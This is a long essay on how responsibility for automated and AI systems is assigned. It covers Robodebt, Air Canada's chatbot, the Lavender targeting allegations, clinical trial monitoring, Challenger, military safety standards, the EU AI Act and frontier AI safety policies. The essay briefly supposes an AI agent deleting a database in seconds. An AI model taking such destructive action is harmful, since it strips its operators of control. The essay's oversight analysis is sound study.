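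Vasquez fits Elish's concept only partly. Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she could have seen what was happening by looking through the windscreen, and she chose to stream a show at work, so it was reasonable to hold her responsible for that. But the criminal case dealt with the few seconds she controlled and left out the months in which her employer removed the safeguards that would have mattered when a driver looked away. The NTSB considers people very poor at monitoring automation for failures, so a safety plan that depended entirely on one attentive person was likely to fail eventually with any driver.

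### Robodebt: people noticed but could not stop it

Robodebt was an automated scheme that the Australian government used from 2015 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic rather than AI. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits.

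Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly claims benefits. Averaging assigns her A$500 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each fortnight that she claimed. The software has done what its designers intended, and a reviewer who checked its sums would find no mistake, because the error is in the criteria.

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). The welfare agency took A$11,500 from a Melbourne woman's bank account without warning, according to Michael West Media's *'Grossly disappointing'* (2026).

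Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began, because lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that using averaged income in this way did not comply with the law. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, still wanted the scheme. Mark Withnell, one of its general managers, intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 during preparation of a Cabinet submission, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*. Cabinet then approved the proposal.

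The social services minister at the time was Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister. The Royal Commission found that he had allowed Cabinet to be misled, because he did not ask why the need for new legislation had disappeared from the advice he received. Morrison rejected this finding.

Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority fits this case. Cabinet had the formal authority to decide, but the officials who controlled what it learned about the law had much of the real authority. This doesn't excuse a minister who could have asked for the legal advice, but giving the decision to the country's most senior elected politicians was not enough to make it informed.

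Many people noticed the problem once the scheme was running. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined several checks that "did not or could not" prevent it from continuing: government lawyers, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner. The tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but the scheme stayed in place, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice*. Each of those decisions settled only one person's debt. The Ombudsman investigated in 2017 but relied on the departments for information and could only recommend changes. Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, said in her statement *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026) that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled that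 investigation.

The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. The government then settled a class action and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised in June 2020 (APRA, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2024).

Welfare recipients, public servants, lawyers and tribunal members all detected the error in Robodebt, but none of them had the authority to change the rule for everyone. The case is a strong counterexample to the idea that oversight fails mainly because people miss errors. Better training for reviewers would have made little difference. If the government had been required to suspend the rule after losing a certain number of tribunal cases, or to publish the legal advice, the scheme might have ended years earlier.

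### The 2026 corruption findings

The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026, the NACC reported that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading the other department in 2015, and Wilson by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 (NACC, 2026). It cleared the other four, including Morrison, and decided not to refer anyone for criminal charges.

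According to SBS, the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading. It made no recommendations. The commission had initially declined to investigate any of the referrals. It reversed that decision only after its inspector found that its head, Paul Brereton, had ties to one of the six people and had not adequately withdrawn from the matter.

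The commission was deciding whether individuals had acted corruptly, a much narrower issue than who should answer for the scheme. A minister who was not corrupt may still have failed to ask an obvious question. The commission found both officials corrupt for deceiving others, not for the averaging rule itself. An official who sincerely believed in the rule might have caused the same losses without committing any offence. Punishing individuals can therefore discourage officials from hiding legal advice, but it is a poor way to make someone answer for a bad rule.

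### Air Canada and its chatbot

It took years to establish responsibility for Robodebt. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred dollars, a Canadian tribunal established responsibility much faster.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and the chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards. The airline refused because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

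Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It also saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the site against another.

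The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had lost money by reasonably relying on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

No employee had reviewed the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal did not need to find an employee to blame. This weakens the argument that a human must approve each output so that someone is responsible. It also makes a responsibility gap unlikely, at least where money is the only remedy at stake.

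The ruling has a narrow reach because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts and the case was about a customer who relied on a false statement. Someone whose loan application a model wrongly rejected would need a different legal argument. The tribunal also did not say who inside Air Canada should have the power to correct the chatbot or switch it off. Having to pay damages of C$650.88 gives the company only a small reason to appoint such a person.

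### Target reviews in Gaza

The most serious claims about token human review come from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *Lavender* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The article relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

According to these sources, a system called Lavender used surveillance data to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army approved the system for wide use after staff checked a sample of its results and found them about 90% accurate. Officers then often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One said that he had "zero added value as a human" apart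 from giving a stamp of approval.

The Israeli military disputed this account and denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said the military's information systems are tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the conditions in international law and military directives.

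These accounts conflict more over what the system did than over how people reviewed its results. A directive can require independent verification while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. Logs of when officers opened and approved each file, and what other intelligence they consulted, could settle much of the dispute. Six people's anonymous testimony can't establish how common such brief reviews were, although their accounts are specific and they say they did the work.

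If the sources are right, the most important decisions came before the 20-second reviews began. Someone decided that 90% accuracy was good enough. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. The sources also said that the number of people marked changed with the score required, and that commanders permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant. The officers who reviewed the names set neither the required score nor the permitted number of deaths. An officer who spent 20 minutes on each file might have removed more people from the list, rightly or wrongly, but would still have been applying those limits.

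### Where responsibility and power came apart

| Case | Person nearest the failure | Who could have changed the system | Who took the blame or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Operators with misleading instruments | Managers, designers, regulators | Operators, in early news coverage |
| Air France 447 | Pilots with confusing warnings | Manufacturer, regulators | Pilots, in American news coverage |
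| Tempe | A driver who could have seen the danger | Uber's executives, Arizona | The driver, in criminal court |
| Robodebt | Staff and tribunal members who could fix single debts at most | Ministers and senior officials | The government, and two officials for deception |
| Air Canada | Nobody | The airline | The airline |
| Gaza, as the officers describe it | Officers with about 20 seconds per name | Commanders | Nobody whom the article identifies |

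Three Mile Island and Air France 447 fit the idea of a moral crumple zone best, Tempe fits it partly, and Robodebt and Air Canada do not. The officers' account of Gaza describes people who could become moral crumple zones if a court ever held them responsible for a wrongful strike while ignoring the limits they worked under. Elish's concept is therefore a useful warning about what can happen to a human reviewer, but not every reviewer is a scapegoat.

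Only in the Air Canada case was it clear who could act. In Tempe and Robodebt, some people had the authority to stop the system, but the people who best understood the problem had to persuade them. Nobody at Uber had the main job of receiving such a warning and acting on it. The Robodebt watchdogs could question the scheme or overturn a single debt, but they could not suspend the scheme. Giving someone clear power to stop the system would have helped in both cases, provided that person received honest information.

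These cases show how people can be held responsible without having real power, but not how often this happens, because nobody holds an inquiry into a benefit scheme that a government lawyer quietly stopped. Even within one company, the frequency of problems can be hard to establish. Miller wrote that an Uber car suffered damage nearly every other day in February 2018, or about 14 times that month. The records Uber gave the NTSB list 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode over about 18 months, or roughly two a month. Miller may have been counting minor damage, or damage that happened while a person was driving.

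Accident reports also leave out most of the accidents that people prevent. After taking control from the software, Uber's drivers could press an icon marked "Critical" to flag the situation as potentially hazardous. Engineers could replay those moments in a simulator to estimate how many would have ended in a crash if the driver had done nothing.

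## Practice outside AI: stopping clinical trials and accepting engineering risk

Unlike Uber's road tests, large clinical trials usually have a data monitoring committee, a small group of experts whose job is to examine the results while the trial is running and look for reasons to stop it. The US drug regulator's current guidance, FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006), generally recommends a committee for any controlled trial that compares rates of death or serious illness. A draft replacement, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), had not taken effect by July 2026.

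### Who sees the results and who decides

The sponsor (the company, university or agency responsible for the trial) usually appoints the committee, which may have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a statistician. The FDA advises sponsors to leave out anyone with a serious financial stake in the result and any doctor who is enrolling patients in the trial.

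In many trials, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug. The committee sees the deaths and side effects in each group, and FDA recommends that it also know which group is getting the drug. Otherwise the committee can't weigh the drug's risks against its benefits, which FDA considers the committee's most critical responsibility. Some people would rather give the committee only the labels A and B, to keep it objective.

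The sponsor normally stays blind to these comparisons. Its staff can join an open session about matters such as recruitment, but they leave before the committee discusses how the groups compare. A sponsor that knew its drug was failing to prevent heart attacks but seemed to reduce strokes might be tempted to make strokes the main outcome.

After each review, the committee recommends that the sponsor stop, change or continue the trial. It most often recommends continuing. A change might mean lowering the dose, excluding patients who face a particular risk, or telling participants about a new danger. The committee can also recommend pausing enrolment until it has resolved an uncertainty.

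The sponsor normally makes the final decision on whether to stop a trial. The international good clinical practice guideline from ICH, a body that brings together drug regulators and the industry, allows a sponsor to contract out its work on a trial but not its ultimate responsibility for participants' safety. The organisation that decides is therefore the one that has to answer for the result. There are exceptions, such as a Dutch pacemaker trial whose protocol, *Right versus left atrial pacing in patients with sick sinus syndrome*, allows the monitoring board itself to stop the study.

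A sponsor with money at stake could reject good advice to stop. Ethics boards are one check because they can act on the committee's recommendation at the hospitals they oversee. The committee also records its recommendations and reasons, and FDA can request its records after the trial. The committee has much of the real authority, since nobody else on the trial's side knows how the groups compare. Under ICH's consultation draft *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the committee can show the sponsor the key results if it recommends stopping.

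The FDA acknowledges that these committees are rarely, if ever, entirely independent, because the sponsor generally chooses the members, defines their task and pays them. An AI developer's safety committee has the same problem when the developer appoints its members.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

If a drug has no effect, the two groups will still differ somewhat by chance. Statisticians divide the difference by its standard error, a measure of how large chance differences typically are, and call the result z. With a single look at the data, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time. A committee that looks five times, and stops as soon as z leaves that range, gives chance five opportunities to mislead it. Its risk of a false alarm rises to about 14%. (With five separate sets of data, the risk would be 23%, but each look reuses the data from the earlier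 ones.)

The O'Brien–Fleming method keeps the total risk at 5% by demanding much stronger evidence early on. For five equally spaced looks, the boundary at look k is:

z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of data collected | Boundary for z | Size of effect needed (last look = 1) | Risk of a false alarm so far if the boundary were always 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 2.5 | 8% |
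| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 1.7 | 11% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 1.25 | 13% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 1 | 14% |

The early looks make a positive final result only a little harder to reach, because the last boundary is just above 1.96. The Pocock method uses the same boundary at every look, about 2.41 for five looks, which makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach a positive result at the end. Casper's *commonbounds* provides software that calculates both kinds of boundary and describes them as guidelines for early stopping.

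The boundaries are guidelines because z measures only one outcome. For example, z might cross the boundary for preventing heart attacks just as signs of liver damage appear, and the committee may then want more data before deciding whether the drug does more good than harm. Stopping for benefit before z crosses the boundary increases the risk of a false alarm, and FDA warns that the results may then be difficult to interpret. Continuing after z has crossed it does not increase that risk, so the committee has more freedom to continue a trial than to stop it early for benefit.

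The FDA also considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. This builds a value judgement into the procedure, as decision theory suggests it should, because exposing patients to a dangerous drug is usually worse than abandoning a useless one.

### A trial stopped for harm

People who have had a heart attack often develop extra heartbeats, which can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. Doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats with drugs would save lives. Flecainide was already on the market for a more serious rhythm disorder, although early safety data had linked it to new rhythm problems, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, compared the drugs flecainide, encainide and moricizine with a placebo.

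Doctors first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 patients had entered this phase. The drugs worked for 1,727 of them, and the researchers randomly assigned these patients to keep taking an active drug or to take a placebo. In April the monitoring board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The investigators published these results after an average of 10 months of follow-up:

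| | Encainide or flecainide (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from, or cardiac arrests due to, a rhythm disturbance | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in every one of these patients, but patients taking them were about two and a half times as likely to die as those not taking them. A doctor treating one of them would have seen an improved heart trace. People with damaged hearts often die suddenly, so a doctor whose patient died could not have known whether the drug was to blame, and only a comparison between the groups could reveal the harm.

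A simple calculation from the deaths gives a z of about 3.9. That would cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at the second of five looks but not at the first, where the boundary is 4.56. The trial had its own statistical plan, so this is only an illustration. A committee that required proof of harm to be as strong as proof of benefit might have had to keep patients on the drugs until the next look.

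The researchers stopped two of the drugs but kept testing moricizine under a revised plan. They later stopped that trial after more deaths and cardiac arrests among patients taking the drug.

### Naming the losses first

The heart trial tested the drugs on survival, the outcome people cared about, instead of on how well they suppressed extra beats. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a method for engineers who design safety-critical systems that requires a similar choice at the start. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the system's stakeholders first name the losses they consider unacceptable, which can include deaths, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of private information.

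The analysts then work through four steps. For the hospital's CT tool, they might look like this:

1. Define the losses and the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss. One loss is a patient dying of an untreated bleed. One hazard is an urgent scan waiting behind routine ones.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who can give instructions to whom and what information comes back. The governance committee directs the clinical lead, who controls how radiologists use the tool and receives reports of missed bleeds.
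3. Look for unsafe control actions. The clinical lead might fail to suspend the tool when it starts missing bleeds, suspend it when there are too few radiologists to cope without it, act too late, or end the suspension too soon.
4. Work out how each of these could happen. For example, reports of missed bleeds might go to the software's supplier and never reach the clinical lead.

This method covers the people in charge as well as the machine. Anyone analysing Robodebt this way would have had to work out what would make a minister suspend the averaging rule, and would have found that losing tribunal cases did not.

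The list of losses covers only part of the authority role. Stakeholders who agree that an untreated bleed is unacceptable must still decide how small its probability has to be before the hospital may use the tool, and STPA deliberately avoids estimating probabilities. The list also depends on whom the analysts count as stakeholders. If they consult the hospital and the supplier but no patients, they may overlook harms that only patients would mention.

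### More serious risks go to more senior officials

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a standard for system safety, deals with the risks that remain after engineers have done what they can. It combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability to give a risk level. The current version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), leaves separate defence instructions to define who may accept each level. Briefing slides published by the National Defense Industrial Association, NDIA (2015), quote the instruction that applied at the time. For an accident in the most severe category, which includes any death, it worked like this:

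| Estimated probability | Risk level | Who had to accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | Component Acquisition Executive, who heads acquisition for a whole service such as the Air Force |
| Remote | Serious | An official at Program Executive Officer level, responsible for a group of programmes |
| Improbable | Medium | The manager of the individual programme |

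Under a 2007 rule, the programme manager had to document the acceptance of a risk before exposing anyone to the hazard. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*, a representative of the system's users must formally agree before an official accepts a serious or high risk. If accidents or field experience later show that a risk is higher than the official believed, someone must accept the revised risk.

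These rules make it hard for an organisation to take on a serious risk without anyone deciding to accept it, and they give the people who will operate the equipment a say. Their weak point is the estimate of probability. If a programme's engineers classify a fatal fault as "improbable" instead of "remote", their own manager can accept the risk without showing it to a senior official. A manager who expects a superior to refuse therefore has a reason to favour the lower estimate. An outside check on the estimates would make it harder to understate the probability.

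### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Cold had made the rubber rings in a joint of one of the booster rockets too stiff to seal it properly, and hot gas escaped through the joint.

NASA had a formal process for deciding whether to launch. Contractors certified that their parts were ready, and several levels of NASA managers reviewed the evidence. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a conference call that the seals might fail in the cold. The company recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest earlier launch.

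NASA managers on the call challenged the evidence because some damage had also occurred on a warm day and the engineers couldn't say at what temperature the seals would fail. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. The company's representatives then left the call to confer for about half an hour. A senior executive told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four Thiokol managers agreed to recommend the launch over the engineers' objections, and one of them signed the recommendation.

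Engineers later told the presidential commission on the accident that NASA had reversed the usual burden of proof. Earlier reviews had required them to show that it was safe to fly, but this time they felt they had to prove that it was unsafe. Their evidence could not prove that, but NASA shouldn't have required such proof. A delay would have done far less harm than losing the crew, so even a modest probability of failure was a good reason to wait. Trial committees do the opposite of what NASA did when they accept weaker evidence for stopping a drug that seems harmful.

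The evidence was also stronger than it looked on the call, which concentrated on flights with damaged seals. The commission considered the flights without damage as well. Heat had damaged seals on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with seal damage is about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because the commission could choose the dividing line after seeing the data. But NASA already had the data on flights without seal damage, and nobody on the call properly compared them with the others.

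The senior NASA officials who made the final decision to launch Challenger did not know that Thiokol had first recommended against launching, or that its engineers still objected. They also didn't know that in July 1985, after serious seal damage, NASA had formally barred launches until someone resolved the problem. Mulloy then waived the restriction for six flights in a row before Challenger's last one. The waivers were recorded, but the records did not reach the officials who could have cancelled the launch.

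### What the better procedures have in common

| Feature | Clinical trials | US military system safety | Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | Boundaries agreed before the first look | Risk levels defined in a standard | No launch limit for seal temperature |
| Independent evidence | Ideally, outside statisticians prepare the results | Limited, since each programme assesses its own risks | Engineers whose employer depended on NASA's business |
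| Named decision-maker | The sponsor, or a steering committee acting for it | An official whose rank matches the risk | Senior officials who did not hear the objections |
| Recorded reason for departing from the rule | Written recommendations and minutes | A documented acceptance before anyone is exposed | Waivers that senior officials did not know about |
| Control over mid-course changes | People who have not seen the results propose most changes | A new acceptance when the known risk changes | Managers reversed the advice in a private discussion |

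None of these features works well alone. Mulloy's objection shows how commitment to existing rules can become dangerous, because he argued against setting a temperature limit on the grounds that none existed. Clinical trials avoid this problem because their committees look for unexpected side effects and can recommend stopping because of them, even if the plan never mentioned them. A threshold fixed in advance should make it harder to continue after bad results without ever making it harder to stop.

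A trial may need a new endpoint partway through because other researchers have published a relevant discovery, but the new endpoint might also make the drug look better. FDA therefore prefers such proposals to come from people who don't know the interim results. Safety changes are an exception because the committee has to see the harm to respond to it. The ICH draft also allows trials to adapt, for example by dropping one of two doses, if the plan includes the options and the expected decision rule beforehand. Where the statistical method permits departures from that rule, the plan should include the reasons that might justify them.

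### How well this transfers to AI

A hospital could test its CT tool much as researchers test a drug. It could use the tool in randomly chosen weeks and record missed bleeds and how long each patient waits for treatment. An outside committee could compare those weeks with the others and check the difference against a boundary the hospital had set beforehand. The hospital would keep the final decision, but the committee's written advice would make it hard for the hospital to ignore bad results quietly.

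Many AI systems are harder to test this way. A drug trial has a defined endpoint, such as death within a year, but no single outcome covers all the tasks a general-purpose assistant can help with, from tax returns to chemistry problems. A drug also stays the same throughout a trial, while a developer may change its model every few weeks, so results for one version may not apply to the next. People usually choose whether to use an AI system and for what, so comparing users with non-users is unreliable.

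Developers can create a comparison group by giving an update to a random half of their users first. This works when the harm is fairly common or there is a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had doubled the rate of harmful actions from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, a developer would need about 235,000 actions in each group. A popular coding agent could take that many actions quickly. But comparing users would miss harm to outsiders, such as people whose data an agent leaks, unless the developer also tracked what happened to them.

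Trials cannot set a stopping threshold for catastrophes by waiting for them to happen. Engineering practice is a better model here because it requires someone to accept the risk before any accident has happened. But it usually relies on an estimated probability, which may be little more than a guess for a new kind of AI. Past data are a poor guide to how often software of any kind will fail, so MIL-STD-882E bases the required amount of analysis and testing on how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. Software that can cause a death with no one able to intervene needs the most. If a programme skips some of that work, the standard treats the gap as a high risk, which a senior official must accept. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, as NASA's process should have done.

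Repeated looks also raise the chance of error when there is no comparison group. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If its developer makes five superficial changes, tests each version on a fresh set of questions and releases the first one to pass, the chance of releasing an unsafe model is about 23%. After 20 attempts it is about 64%. A developer can limit this risk by deciding beforehand how many attempts to allow, raising the pass mark for later ones and recording every failure.

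Trial committees can also be too slow to halt an AI agent. Some meet only once a year, and an agent can delete a database in seconds. Such a committee could still decide whether to restart the agent.

Trials also gain legitimacy from the consent of the people they put at risk, which many AI systems lack. The ICH guideline requires researchers to explain the foreseeable risks to participants, tell them about new information that might change their minds, and let them withdraw at any time without penalty. A sponsor therefore never accepts a risk entirely on a patient's behalf. When an algorithm scores people's welfare claims, they usually have no such choice, so the agency needs some other authority, such as a law, to expose them to the risk of a wrong decision.

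## Laws and company frameworks: who may stop, revise or continue an AI system

A rule that gives someone real authority over an AI system has to specify who sets the stopping threshold, who judges whether the system has crossed it, who may stop the system, who may change the criteria, and who can inspect or overrule the person in charge. Governments have answered some of these questions for high-risk systems and weapons. For the most capable general-purpose models, the companies that build them still answer most of these questions.

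### Public rules for high-risk systems and weapons

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as an employer or a hospital, to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the organisation has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

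The Act is fairly clear about who can stop a system. An individual overseer can interrupt it, the organisation using it must suspend it if there is a serious risk, and national regulators can order the supplier to withdraw it. The Act is much vaguer about the threshold for stopping one. Suppliers judge for themselves which remaining risks are acceptable, and a hospital that complied with both articles would still have to decide how many missed bleeds justified suspending its CT tool.

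The Act originally applied these duties to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as lifts from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, pushes the first date back to as late as 2 December 2027 and the second to as late as 2 August 2028.

In 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, judged many common assumptions about human oversight too optimistic. Article 14 depends on a similarly doubtful assumption, that someone with the power to stop a system will notice when to stop it. Green's criticism that oversight rules can make faulty systems look safe therefore also applies to Article 14.

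The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each attack, but senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before the armed forces use it, with exceptions for some defensive systems. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree each time, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Unlike the AI Act, the directive specifies which officials accept the risk. But the department doesn't normally publish these reviews, so outsiders can't see what risk the officials accepted.

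### The companies' own frameworks

METR is a non-profit organisation that tests the most capable AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies that leading developers have written for these models. Common elements include conditions for halting development, internal and external accountability, and procedures for updating the policy. The companies differ considerably in whom they put in charge.

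Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff write a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the dangers of the company's models, the safeguards against those dangers, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or deploy. Much as in the military, named officials accept the risk and record their reasons. But both work for the company, which profits from continuing, and the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

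After deciding, the two officials inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that can elect most of the board. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for continuing depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Requiring this approval is useful because any company with a reckless competitor can make the same argument.

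Outside reviewers might not give their opinion until after the decision. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It hopes eventually to have the review finished before the board and the trust consider the report. When Anthropic starts using a much riskier model internally, it has 30 days from recognising the risk to publish an analysis, so it can use the model before publishing.

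OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives more people a formal role. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends the safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains the framework's two capability thresholds. Models with High capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, need adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical capability, meaning it could open up new routes to severe harm, it also needs safeguards during development.

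However, the committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it, a power that a clinical trial's monitoring committee normally lacks. This power comes from agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who secured 20 concessions when OpenAI restructured in 2025, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring. The agreements also require directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security.

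The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. According to the Foundation, the committee's chair is Zico Kolter, and its newest member, Paul Christiano, has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The members have formal authority over releases, but they depend on OpenAI's staff for much of what they know about a model, so the staff may keep much of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

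The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* is less specific about who decides. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Once a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's governance bodies must find the case adequate before deployment, but the framework doesn't name an official who must answer for the decision.

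| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises on the risk | Internal experts, with comments from staff and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety teams |
| Who decides whether to continue | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | Corporate governance bodies |
| The board's role | Learns of decisions afterwards, but must approve those based heavily on marginal risk | A committee oversees decisions and can halt a release | No defined role |
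| Who may change the thresholds | The board, on a proposal from the two officials and in consultation with the trust | Leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The company, after periodic reviews |

All three companies set their own thresholds and judge whether their own models have crossed them. Anthropic has the strictest rule for changing its criteria, because its chief executive can't change them without the board. OpenAI has the strongest power to overrule a release, which came from an agreement with public officials.

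### How Anthropic loosened its policy

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic removed this promise, its best-known commitment, in version 3.0 of the policy on 24 February 2026. It now presents its most demanding safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it supports but doesn't commit to following alone.

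Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

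Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong case that its models are safe. Anthropic is most worried about a different situation, in which several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless. It says it would strongly consider a pause in that case but doesn't promise one.

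The argument about competitors is serious, but it can lead to a level of risk that nobody has agreed to. Suppose five companies each add one percentage point to the annual probability of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would only reduce the total from about 5% to about 4%. If all five continue for that reason, the world faces a risk of about 5% a year, although each company has considered only its own share. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring an assessment of overall risk, but no company can accept the total risk on everyone's behalf.

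OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take competitors' actions into account. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to announce the change and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them.

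Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its old thresholds, for automating AI research. It also said that crossing this threshold was becoming hard to rule out with confidence and that the judgment required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Such a long rewrite was probably already under way by then, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. But because Anthropic judges its own models and writes its own criteria, it can't easily dispel that suspicion.

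Smaller amendments raise the same difficulty. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed several shortfalls, including completing one round of tests three days late and not designing the tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy required. The next version extended the interval between tests from three months to six and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic argued that rushing made tests worse, and that nobody yet knew how to calculate such a margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, but the amendments also allowed what had previously been shortfalls.

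In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for models that might help people make biological weapons. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or any employee working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was many people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards than from theft. Eight days after the amendment took effect, the company released its first model under that standard.

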